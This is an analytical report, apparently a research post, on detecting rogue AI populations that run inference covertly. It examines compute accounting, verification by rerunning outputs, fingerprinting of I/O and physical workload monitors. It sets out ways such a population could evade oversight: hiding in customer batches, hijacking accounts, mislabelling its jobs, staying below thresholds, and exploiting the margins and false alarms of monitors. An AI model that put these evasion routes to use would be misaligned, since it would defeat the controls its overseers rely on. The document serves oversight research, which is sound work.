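A rogue population would have to do much more than this. People planned the original campaigns and collected the money, and in the email case Puri assumes that the attacker already has access to company accounts. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out such campaigns. A population that had to plan, earn money and avoid capture would probably need larger models, and more of them.

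Puri argues that governments could not catch these campaigns by lowering their computing thresholds, because legitimate work needs as much computing or more. Puri compares the campaigns with five ordinary jobs, including a day of transcription at a 20-person call centre, the prediction of 559 protein structures and the training of a recommender system. Puri says that each job needs more computing than any of the campaigns, but this is too strong, because the call centre needs less than a campaign of 50,000 posts. A model needs about two operations per parameter for every token, so writing 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 10¹⁶ operations, while Puri puts the call centre's day at no more than 10¹⁴. Training the recommender takes at least 10¹⁸, however, so the overlap still supports the conclusion that a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would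 also stop a lot of ordinary science and business.

Puri concludes that rules based on computing leave a serious gap for small models, and suggests that governments also test what models can do and help institutions withstand attacks. Puri still expects computing rules to limit harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and swarms of drones.

### If defenders run more AI too

The population's share will fall 81-fold only if the population needs to do no more work in two years than it does today. It may need to do more, because the companies, banks and governments it acts against will also be running more AI. In the original calculation, the fleet's total work grows 81-fold in two years, because the fleet has nine times as many H100-equivalents and each does nine times as much. If the defenders' AI grows at that rate and the population has to keep pace, it will need 45,000 of the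 fleet's 144 million H100-equivalents, which is still one in 3,200.

The truth could lie in between. Suppose that the work the population must do grows as the defenders' work raised to some power *a*. Then:

share after two years ÷ share today = 81^(a − 1)

If *a* is 0, the defenders' growth makes no difference and the share falls 81-fold. If *a* is 1, the share stays the same. If *a* is 0.5, the population has to do nine times as much work, but the gain in efficiency exactly offsets this. It therefore still needs 5,000 H100-equivalents, and its share falls ninefold. Nobody has measured *a*, and it surely varies between kinds of harm.

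Defenders will also have better models. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If every copy in the rogue population had to match those models, the population's computing use would grow roughly as fast as the fleet at the lower end of that range, while at the upper end its share of the fleet would rise steeply.

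Absolute numbers matter most when the target does not get stronger as AI improves. The clearest example is an attack with a pathogen. Puri notes that designing one might take very little computing, while a defender with far more computing would still have to produce a vaccine and get it to people. Other examples are deceiving people who have no AI to screen their calls and messages, and stealing from organisations that neglect their defences. Puri cites surveys in which many organisations were struggling to deal with AI threats, often for lack of money or expertise. Better protection at the strongest companies does not necessarily make theft harder, because a thief can choose the weakest target.

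A rogue population's strength relative to its opponents would decide whether it could outdo AI companies at research, break into networks that AI agents constantly repair, or defeat an army. Ngo's argument that rogue AIs would have to keep up with the leading companies was also about relative strength. Avoiding capture is partly a contest too, because investigators can use AI to search records and payments. Drone swarms are harder to classify, because the damage they do depends on how many drones there are, but a state can respond with its own drones.

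Ordinary inference best hides a rogue AI population with limited aims. A population that meant to overpower a world full of AI would have to keep growing. That growth would be easier for the owners of its chips to notice, since renting 45,000 H100-equivalents would cost more than $500 million a year at 2025 prices.

### Checking each chip separately

A shrinking share matters much less if operators check every server separately, because the result of checking one server does not depend on how many honest servers are running elsewhere. Suppose the population's 5,000 chips fill 625 whole servers, with eight H100s each, and a check has a 1 percent chance of recognising a rogue server. If the checks succeed or fail independently, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶²⁵, or 99.8 percent.

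Efficiency gains lower the chance of detection because they reduce the number of rogue servers. After two years of threefold gains a year, the population fills only 70 servers, and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 50 percent. For the 300 copies that fit on two servers today, the chance is 2 percent. Checking servers separately therefore offsets the ninefold fall in the rogue share caused by the fleet's growth, but not the ninefold fall caused by efficiency.

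Even these odds are optimistic, since a monitor that misjudges one rogue server will probably misjudge others doing the same work. A larger fleet also means more checks to pay for and more false alarms to investigate. Checking a server can single out a rogue population only if the population has that server to itself. If its requests are batched with paying customers' requests, almost all the work on each chip is legitimate, and the operator would have to account for each request individually.

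## Proposals to account for all inference instead of searching it

Under these proposals, operators would account for every request by declaring what their chips had done, and a verifier would check the declarations. Any computing left unexplained would be the warning sign, so nobody would have to recognise a rogue population by its behaviour.

Researchers developed this idea mostly with rival governments in mind. A state might limit its own AI only if it could check that other states were doing the same. The methods could also expose a rogue population, though some suit that purpose much better than others.

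### What a verifier would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper published before formal peer review, describes in detail how such checks could be combined. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with specialists. Under the proposed scheme, organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing would confidentially declare which chips they have and what they run on them. The declarations would cover models, code, training data, and users' prompts with the resulting outputs.

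A verifier would then have to establish four things:

- The chips really did the declared work.
- The declared work complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared collection of chips.

A violator can choose whichever check is weakest. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 99 percent of the time and the fourth only 10 percent, the violator's risk of being caught is about 10 percent. A rogue population on declared chips would normally show up as undeclared work. Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem, which depends on legal powers and intelligence gathering as well as technology.

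Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The 100,000 copies on 5,000 chips in the worked example would qualify if they ran for that long, but the 300 copies on two servers would not. Baker and colleagues set the limit high partly to avoid intruding on small users, and they concede that advanced AI might be dangerous on a smaller scale.

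These proposals account for computing because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little space that they are easy to conceal.

The declarations would contain an AI company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking them on a small, secure cluster. The verifier would supply and guard the machines, and the operator would control what information left the cluster. The result could be as short as "pass" or "fail".

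### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each would cover all four questions, so a verifier using several layers would have a backup if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the model, code and data they used | Hackers can probably defeat current versions |
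| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declaration | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | The verifier estimates total work from readings such as power draw, and reruns samples of the declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Depends on how many employees know, and on their loyalties |
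| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather evidence from people, computers and communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the answers are still theoretical. They expect violators could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in the relevant security features of its own and AMD's chips. Hardware flaws are also expensive to fix. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

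The three layers that rely on people need less preparation. A company that broke the rules on purpose would have many potential informants, since OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. These layers are much weaker against a rogue AI population, which needs no human accomplices, because employees cannot report what they have not noticed. Baker and colleagues also anticipate that fewer people will know what an AI company is doing as AI takes over more of the work.

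### How the accounts would balance

Compute accounting compares the work that chips could have done with the work that their operator declares. A simple version counts chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour:

unexplained = available − needed for declared work − idle or broken

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares that the chips produced 234 trillion tokens and were idle or broken for 3.4 million chip-hours. At the worked example's rate of 1,000 tokens a second, an H100 produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, so the declared work needed 65 million chip-hours. That leaves 3.6 million chip-hours unexplained, equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month, which is enough for 100,000 rogue copies.

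This result depends on an accurate estimate of how fast the chips work. If they averaged 950 tokens a second, the declared work needed 68.4 million chip-hours and only about 0.2 million are unexplained. An error of 5 percent is enough to hide the whole population or to make an innocent operator look guilty. The population of 300 copies would be far harder to find, because its 15 chips would use only 0.015 percent of the available chip-hours.

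A verifier that distrusts the operator also needs its own evidence of how hard the chips worked. Baker and colleagues would look for declared jobs that took longer than expected, chips that drew more power than the work required, and readings that did not fit the declared kind of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a version of this last check by comparing the current supplied to a chip with earlier recordings of permitted work. The check is only as reliable as those recordings. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to predict a workload's normal speed and power use. They also doubt that sensors could reliably reveal small deployments, which could fall within the margin of error.

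Counting chip-hours is particularly likely to miss extra work in inference. A server whose batch is only half full can often answer more requests without running any longer, so the extra work would barely change the total. To detect that work, the verifier would have to account for individual requests.

### Checking which model produced an output

The accounts are of little use if the operator can invent the work it declares. One way to check is to rerun a declared request and compare the outputs, but the same model often gives different answers to the same request. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which other researchers sent one request to a large open-weight model 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different answers, even though they had set it to choose the most likely token every time.

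The differences come from rounding. A chip stores only a limited number of digits for each number, so it can get slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests in the batch. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects every token the model generates after it.

Most services also choose tokens partly at random. Karvonen and colleagues control for this by giving the operator and the verifier the same seed, a number that determines the random choices. At each step, a model scores every token it could write next. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the finished text, adds the same noise, and finds the token that it would have picked. It then calculates:

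gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the operator's token

If the tokens match, the gap is zero. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs. Checking a text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, because a model can process a finished text all at once.

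Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether an operator had replaced a model with a cheaper version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Some other changes took a few thousand tokens to detect. The method was less sensitive when honest runs came from more than one type of chip, because normal differences between chips made a small change in settings harder to detect.

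Another approach, proposed in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), is for the provider to record the numbers passing between blocks of the model and store a fingerprint of them. A customer can later pick a block, recalculate it in a protected part of a processor, and check that the numbers agree. Replacing the model or making up an output should produce a mismatch. However, Karvonen and colleagues warn that checks of internal values alone can show only that a model could have processed a text, not that the model wrote it.

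It may be possible to eliminate the variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce outputs bit for bit if the operator records the type of chip, the batch size and certain other settings. This works on Nvidia systems that avoid one class of operations, and it does not slow the chips. The verifier could also imitate the chips in software on ordinary processors, so it would not have to trust the operator's brand of chip. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one. At that rate, checking one token in a million would add at least 1 percent to the cost of computing.

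Exact reproduction could also help detect rogue requests that share a batch with customers' requests. Batch size affects rounding, so a server that handled 160 requests while its operator declared 120 could leave traces in the customers' outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* notes that some newer software, including DeepSeek-V4's, gives the same result whatever the batch size, so the outputs alone contain no such trace.

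All these methods test whether the declared model produced the declared output. A rogue copy running on the declared model with the declared settings would pass if the operator had listed its requests.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

An operator could also falsify its records after the fact. To prevent this, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose fixing a record of all traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre. Their scheme has four steps:

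1. **Capture.** All connections to the outside world pass through a gateway. The gateway standardises the technical details and timing of the messages, which leaves less room for hidden information.
2. **Hash.** The gateway converts each group of messages into a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the messages would change the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the messages.
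3. **Timestamp.** The gateway sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives a copy, and both sides can record when each hash arrived. The operator stores the original messages.
4. **Proof.** The verifier later picks some of the hashes. For each one, the operator sends the original prompts and outputs to a secure facility, which reruns the work, rebuilds the messages and calculates their hash. If it matches the earlier hash, the declared work explains that piece of traffic.

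Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters in the optical cables let each side watch the signals without being able to change them.

The verifier can check a sample of the hashes. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for checking servers separately. The total amount of traffic doesn't affect this probability. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that misreported 0.1 percent of its records. They assume a cluster of 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second, twice the worked example's rate per chip. A population of 100,000 copies would account for 2.5 percent of those tokens. If all its tokens left the building under false records, 120 checks would have a 95 percent chance of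 finding one. For 300 copies, the verifier would need about 40,000 checks for the same chance, and 3,200 checks would have only a 21 percent chance.

The storage would be cheap for a large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of messages a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That would fill 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. These estimates are deliberately high and assume that every token travels in its own message with about 200 bytes of packaging. More efficient formats could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude, but the €22.5 million covers only the drives, not backups or rerunning the work.

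Nobody has yet demonstrated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while their example cluster would send out 320 gigabits a second, about 8,000 times as much. They point out that commercial equipment already does many of the separate tasks at high speed, including for stock exchanges that must keep exact records of trades. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts.

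Other measures would be needed to judge whether declared work is acceptable, find undeclared data centres, and secure the building against other means of communication. The proposal also depends on accurate reruns. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the remaining variation in outputs could allow 40 megabits of hidden data per second to leave a cluster of 200,000 chips. At that speed, a complicit operator could copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Reproducing outputs exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

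A more basic limit is that the gateway records only what crosses the boundary. A rogue population's copies could do a great deal of reasoning inside the building and send out very little. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that catching such hidden work would require separate measurements of how much the chips are doing. Fingerprinting would therefore complement compute accounting rather than replace it. Their estimates also cover only customer traffic, whereas about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development.

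### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include declarations and reruns in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors could check declared work and also use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and features built into the chips. If they could not rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

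The population of 300 copies would fit below this limit, because it needs only 15 H100s. The limit is still much stricter than the thousands of chips Baker and colleagues have in mind, and Scher and colleagues expect it to be hard to enforce. They also argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, not just on their share of the total. The same is true of a margin of error. If verifiers could account for all but 1 percent of a fleet of 16 million H100-equivalents, the remainder could run 3.2 million copies of the model in the worked example.

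Scher and colleagues wrote their rules on monitoring chips mainly to prevent large training runs. They would let people keep using existing AI services and suggest connecting chips with slow cables that allow inference but not training. Such cables would do little to hinder a rogue population, which needs only inference.

Scher and colleagues write that it is "unclear how difficult it would be" to monitor inference. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. AI companies already monitor for some uses, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know whether this monitoring is comprehensive or would remain reliable with more capable models. They warn that checking that AI is used only in permitted ways could become more expensive, or even impossible, if AI advances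 much further before an agreement takes effect.

They also say that once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments will have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. In August 2025, more than a year ago, they thought it was not obvious that inference on existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. METR has since concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, a danger that a ban on training would not remove.

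### An honest operator with an intruder

Accounting works best when the operator is honest and a rogue population has broken into its systems. The operator can examine its own chips without risking its trade secrets, and it can compare its records with its telemetry one server at a time. A server that is busy when the records list it as idle is suspicious, even if the data centre's total is off by 5 percent. This comparison could expose the 300 copies if nothing else runs on their two servers.

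The operator's list of jobs is the weak point. A rogue AI inside a developer's systems might be able to submit jobs or change the software that keeps the records. If its work is listed as an employee's experiment, the records will account for every chip-hour. The employee could deny running the experiment, but only if someone asked about it. Likewise, a population that hijacked a customer's account would appear in the records as that customer, who might not notice until the bill arrived.

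Fingerprinting would expose records that the intruder altered later, because they would no longer match the hashes the verifier already held. It would not help if the records contained the real prompts and outputs but named the wrong person as their source, because the chips would have done the work described and the rerun would match.

### A complicit or compromised operator

An operator might help the population, or the population might control the operator's systems. In either case, the declaration could be false from the start, so the verifier would need evidence the operator could not tamper with. If the operator leaves the population's work out of the declaration, the accounts will show unexplained chip-hours. If it invents customer requests to explain those hours, the requests will not match any recorded traffic, and random checks may expose them.

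The technology is also least ready in this situation. The verifier could not rely on current security features in chips, nobody has built the gateway, and sensors may have too wide a margin of error to reveal even 5,000 chips in a large data centre. Rerunning sampled outputs is the strongest part, and researchers have tested it on real models, but it checks only the work that the operator chose to declare.

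Whistleblowers could help if people at the company were knowingly involved, but they would have nothing to report if the AI population had taken control without their knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud company's failure to report a customer's violation could be a sign of complicity. This would be a poor test for a compromised company, which might stay silent because its monitoring had failed. Baker and colleagues also propose responding gradually to ambiguous findings, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations. An honest company that had lost control of its systems would have good reason to cooperate.

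A complicit operator might also declare the population's requests accurately but attribute them to a fictitious customer. The declarations would then account for all the computing and traffic, and the verifier would have to find out who the customer was.

### A rogue population that pays its bills

The population could also be a paying customer of a company that sells inference. The company would accurately declare which model it ran, how many tokens it produced and which account ordered them. A rerun would give the same tokens, the hashes would match and no chip-hours would be missing. This would be true whether the account ran 300 copies or 100,000, and no responsible human would know that the copies were working.

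Accounting can prove that an account ordered the work, but not that a person was behind the account. A verifier could catch this population only by checking whether the declared work complied with the rules, and only if the population was breaking one. The rules could, for example, require an identified person to answer for every large account, or require operators to screen prompts and outputs for signs of rogue activity.

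The scheme that Baker and colleagues describe could include screening, with the secure cluster testing prompts and outputs and reporting only whether they passed. But somebody would first have to define what rogue activity looks like, and Baker and colleagues consider translating policy goals into technical rules an unsolved problem. Accounting for all inference would therefore still require searching paying customers' work for suspicious activity, which it was meant to make unnecessary.

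If the population rented whole servers, the cloud company might know only that a customer had paid for them. Baker and colleagues would require declarations from large users of computing as well as from its owners, so a population renting 5,000 chips for several months would have to explain what it was doing, but one with two servers would not.

Accounting would still make a paying population easier to investigate. Under the fingerprinting proposal, the operator would keep the population's prompts and outputs for as long as the agreement required, and could not change them without creating a mismatch. If a bank reported a fraud or a company found an intruder in its network, investigators could trace the account and read what the copies had written. However, they would not know where to look in the archive until somebody noticed the harm. The archive would also contain every honest customer's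 private conversations.

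## Whether physical signals can tell one inference workload from another

If sensors could identify the servers doing suspicious work, investigators would know where to look in such an archive. A busy chip draws current, heats up and fills its memory, and a monitor can record all of this without reading a customer's text. Researchers published several tests of such monitors in 2026, but almost all of them test whether a monitor can tell that a chip is training a model. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the usual task as sorting workloads into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. This sorting would put a rogue population that only ran copies of itself in the same category as paying customers' inference.

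### Why training stands out

To produce a token, a chip passes the text so far through the model's layers, a step called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an optimiser update, which makes those changes.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that nobody can train a model without this extra computing. But a power meter does not count tokens, so a high reading could also come from a server answering more requests. Rahman and Tajdari also compared how many calculations different workloads perform for each byte they move to or from memory. For 101 of the 286 non-training settings they tried, this ratio fell within the range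 of training. A monitor therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

The optimiser update produces one such change. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this step does the most to make training recognisable. They think the chip spends most of the step waiting for memory, which would explain why power draw briefly dips.

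Large training runs also draw power in a regular cycle, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power falling by about 30 percent during each exchange.

Inference has no such beat because requests arrive at random and each server regroups them at every step. Changes in power draw largely cancel out across independent servers. If the power draw of *N* chips rises and falls together, the swing in their total power is *N* times that of one chip, but if the chips vary independently, it is about √*N* times as large. For 5,000 chips that each vary by 100 watts, those swings are 500 kilowatts and about 7 kilowatts.

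### Readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of chip, ranging from a laptop processor to the B200, a data-centre chip two generations newer than the A100 and one newer than the H100. Of the recordings, 867 were of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They had disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

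They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate training from everything else. It classified 98.2 percent of 30-second stretches correctly. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training. On types of chip it had not learned from, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate for undisguised work.

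Disguise affected detection more than the type of chip did. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the detector to recognise them. After retraining, the detector caught every kind of disguise it had learned from. When they withheld one kind at a time from the retraining, it caught 92 percent of the withheld kind on average. For the two kinds designed with full knowledge of an earlier detector, it caught 87 percent and 43 percent, the latter being the lowest rate for any kind. Disguised training that used several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6 percent or more.

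These tests never used more than eight chips in one server. They also included no service that answered many users at once, which matters more because a rogue population would hide among such services. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can alter the readings. That may be reasonable for a cloud company watching a customer, but a complicit operator controls the software that reports the readings.

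### Current measured from outside

A verifier could avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100, and sampled the current 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. The ordinary work covered 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI workload.

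Their detector sorted ordinary work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. They also tested it on four kinds of disguise, each time after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the disguised training in three cases and 48 to 88 percent in the fourth. Adding a test for the dip left by the optimiser update raised the fourth figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

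Kimpson's solo paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests the opposite approach. Its monitor learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. In the main test, the chip ran inference interrupted by short episodes of training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that counted, typically within three seconds.

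The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, though the test was too short to rule out a true alarm rate during inference of up to about six an hour.

The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of them completely, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly during that activity, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Other errors produced no such alarms. In one test, an activity was missing from the recordings that taught the monitor what was normal but present in those that set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, while raising no alarms on honest work. Recordings contaminated with training could also make the monitor miss episodes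 without any sign of a fault.

An inspector therefore cannot assume that nothing is wrong just because the monitor has flagged nothing. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag. The test work must closely resemble the permitted work, because a partly blinded monitor can still flag obvious training.

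### Power measured at the building

A sensor on every chip would be a lot of equipment to install and guard. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter on a data centre's power supply could find a large training run. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated five-minute readings. Each simulated data centre ran one main job, either training or inference, alongside eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data.)

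Their program searched for the beat of training and followed it as it sped up or slowed down. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of readings from inference raised a false alarm, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, compared with 10 million for Gargiulo and Kulp.

Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of training is better supported than their simulation of inference. They took the training simulation from a published model based on measurements of real hardware, but they devised the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real servers. The false-alarm rate depends on the simulated inference, so it is the less certain of the two headline figures.

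Some legitimate inference may also follow a regular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues give the examples of a company testing a model on a large batch of questions and a group of servers that only processes prompts. Either could produce meter readings that look like training.

### Why these results do not carry over

A rogue copy produces text using forward passes alone. It has no backward passes, optimiser updates or regular data exchange among thousands of chips, so it lacks the signs that expose training. A perfect training detector would correctly label every rogue server "inference", so as these detectors improve, they will miss a rogue population more reliably.

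They would still be useful if the population did some training, for example to make a smaller version of itself. But a population that kept using its existing model would not have to take that risk. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly argues that, under an international agreement, a verifier who knows only how much computing goes to training and how much to inference cannot rule out covert development or deployment of AI.

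Kimpson's monitor may avoid this problem in some cases, because it checks whether the work matches the operator's declaration rather than whether the work is training. Its alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It could well expose rogue inference on a server that the operator had declared idle or reserved for weather simulations.

On a server declared to be running a language model, the permitted recordings would already contain inference. A rogue copy would stand out only if its signal differed from honest inference by more than honest inference varies from day to day. Kimpson found that this variation could be large. Using recordings that spanned about four minutes of one run, the monitor flagged 11 percent of the rest of that run and 29 percent of the work done on other days with the same model, chip and task.

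Recording over several days solved this problem, and the monitor then flagged only 5 of 850 stretches of ordinary text generation. But it did so by accepting a wider range of signals as normal, so unauthorised inference could more easily fall within that range.

### How specific the signals are

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* suggests that the gap between permitted and other workloads could be narrow. The monitor scores each five-second stretch by how little it resembles the permitted work. Permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while honest training, non-AI work and the hidden training that most resembled permitted work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson calls the signature specific "by a thin margin". The hidden training's lowest score was only 0.017 above the highest plausible alarm threshold.

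Training differs physically from inference, so two inference jobs would probably be even harder to tell apart than training and inference. Kimpson recorded only one model, so did not measure how the signals differ between two models, let alone between two users of the same model.

One result shows that a sensor can distinguish stages of inference. A model first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its response. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while during writing they wait for memory. When Kimpson left prefill out of the permitted recordings, the monitor flagged all of the prefill.

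A sensor might therefore be used to estimate how much of its time a server spends reading. Agents often read more than a chatbot answering short questions, so a server full of agents might look different from one full of casual conversations. That difference would be a clue on a server that should have no agents, but companies run many agents of their own.

The most direct attempt to tell inference workloads apart is by Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*. Their method uses performance counters, which record what happens inside the chip during each calculation, including how much data the chip loads. These counts depend on the number and width of the model's layers, so they can indicate the model's size. Rahman and Tajdari report that the method identified inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. They caution against comparing these figures with their own 98.2 percent, which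 is for spotting training rather than separating families of inference workloads.

The code in sept-usc's *Wave* repository tests whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as the operator claims. The trials use configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three types of Nvidia chip, with claims set 25 percent above or below the true size. A customer could use such a test to check that a cloud company had not substituted a smaller model for the one it had sold.

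A size check could also expose a rogue population that had loaded its own model onto someone else's server. It would not help if the population used the model that was supposed to be there, because the number of bytes loaded for a layer does not depend on who sent the request or whether they had permission.

The method is also very slow. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a request that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds. They consider it impractical to run continuously. An operator could instead check one request in 1,000, which would add about 1.2 to 5.3 percent to the total computing time if the sampled requests were of average length. That might be acceptable, but it would still reveal only which kind of model was running.

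Physical signals may contain much more information than these monitors extract. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks by other researchers that recovered a model's structure, its parameters and even users' text. A monitor that could do this would no longer protect customers' privacy. It could also miss a rogue copy, just as someone reading the requests directly could, because the copy's text can look like ordinary business.

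A modest next experiment could test how well the current reveals which model was running, without any new measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, which include 170 of inference, ten for each of the 17 models, but they put all 170 in a single class. Testing for rogue use would be harder, because the comparison would have to hold the model, software, batch size and type of task constant, which would leave little for a power sensor to detect.

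### False alarms across a large fleet

Even a monitor that could recognise rogue inference would have to be extremely accurate to be useful across the world's fleet. In the worked example, the population occupies 625 eight-chip servers in a world fleet equivalent to 2 million of them. If the monitor checks every server once, the share of its alarms that are genuine is:

genuine share = (rogue servers × detection rate) ÷ (rogue servers × detection rate + honest servers × false-alarm rate)

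With a detection rate of 95 percent, the monitor would flag about 594 of the 625 rogue servers. The number of honest servers it flagged would depend on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Rogue servers flagged | Honest servers flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 594 | 19,994 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 594 | 1,999 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 594 | 200 | 75% |

If each alarm took one person a day to investigate, the alarms in the first row would take that person about 80 years and those in the last row about three. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one honest server in 3,400.

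An alarm is much less likely to be genuine if the rogue population is smaller. The 300 copies that fit on two servers would account for less than 1 percent of alarms even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, because the honest fleet would still produce 200 false alarms. If the number of chips and efficiency both tripled each year, the 100,000 copies would occupy only 70 of 18 million servers after two years. At the same false-alarm rate, fewer than 4 percent of alarms would then be genuine.

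Current detectors are far from the required accuracy, even for detecting training. If 625 servers were secretly training and Rahman and Tajdari's detector performed as it did in their tests, it would catch 618 of them and wrongly flag about 61,000 other servers. Only 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. Rahman and Tajdari note that a user can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more training.

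To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.01 percent, a researcher would also need about 30,000 independent recordings of honest work without a single false alarm. In five-second stretches, that is 42 hours of data, and consecutive stretches from the same job are not really independent. Kimpson's main test included less than half an hour of honest inference, and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the individual stretches. It avoided false alarms only because it required three suspicious stretches out of five before raising an alarm.

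A false-alarm rate measured on one collection of honest work may not hold for another. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published recordings and tested it on the new recordings. The version that had learned to recognise disguised training labelled all of the permitted prompt-reading as training, while the version that had not learned from disguises mislabelled only 2.4 percent of it. The rebuilt detector was somewhat less accurate than the original, so this is not an exact test of their work, but it suggests that teaching a detector to recognise disguised training can make it flag an entire category of ordinary inference.

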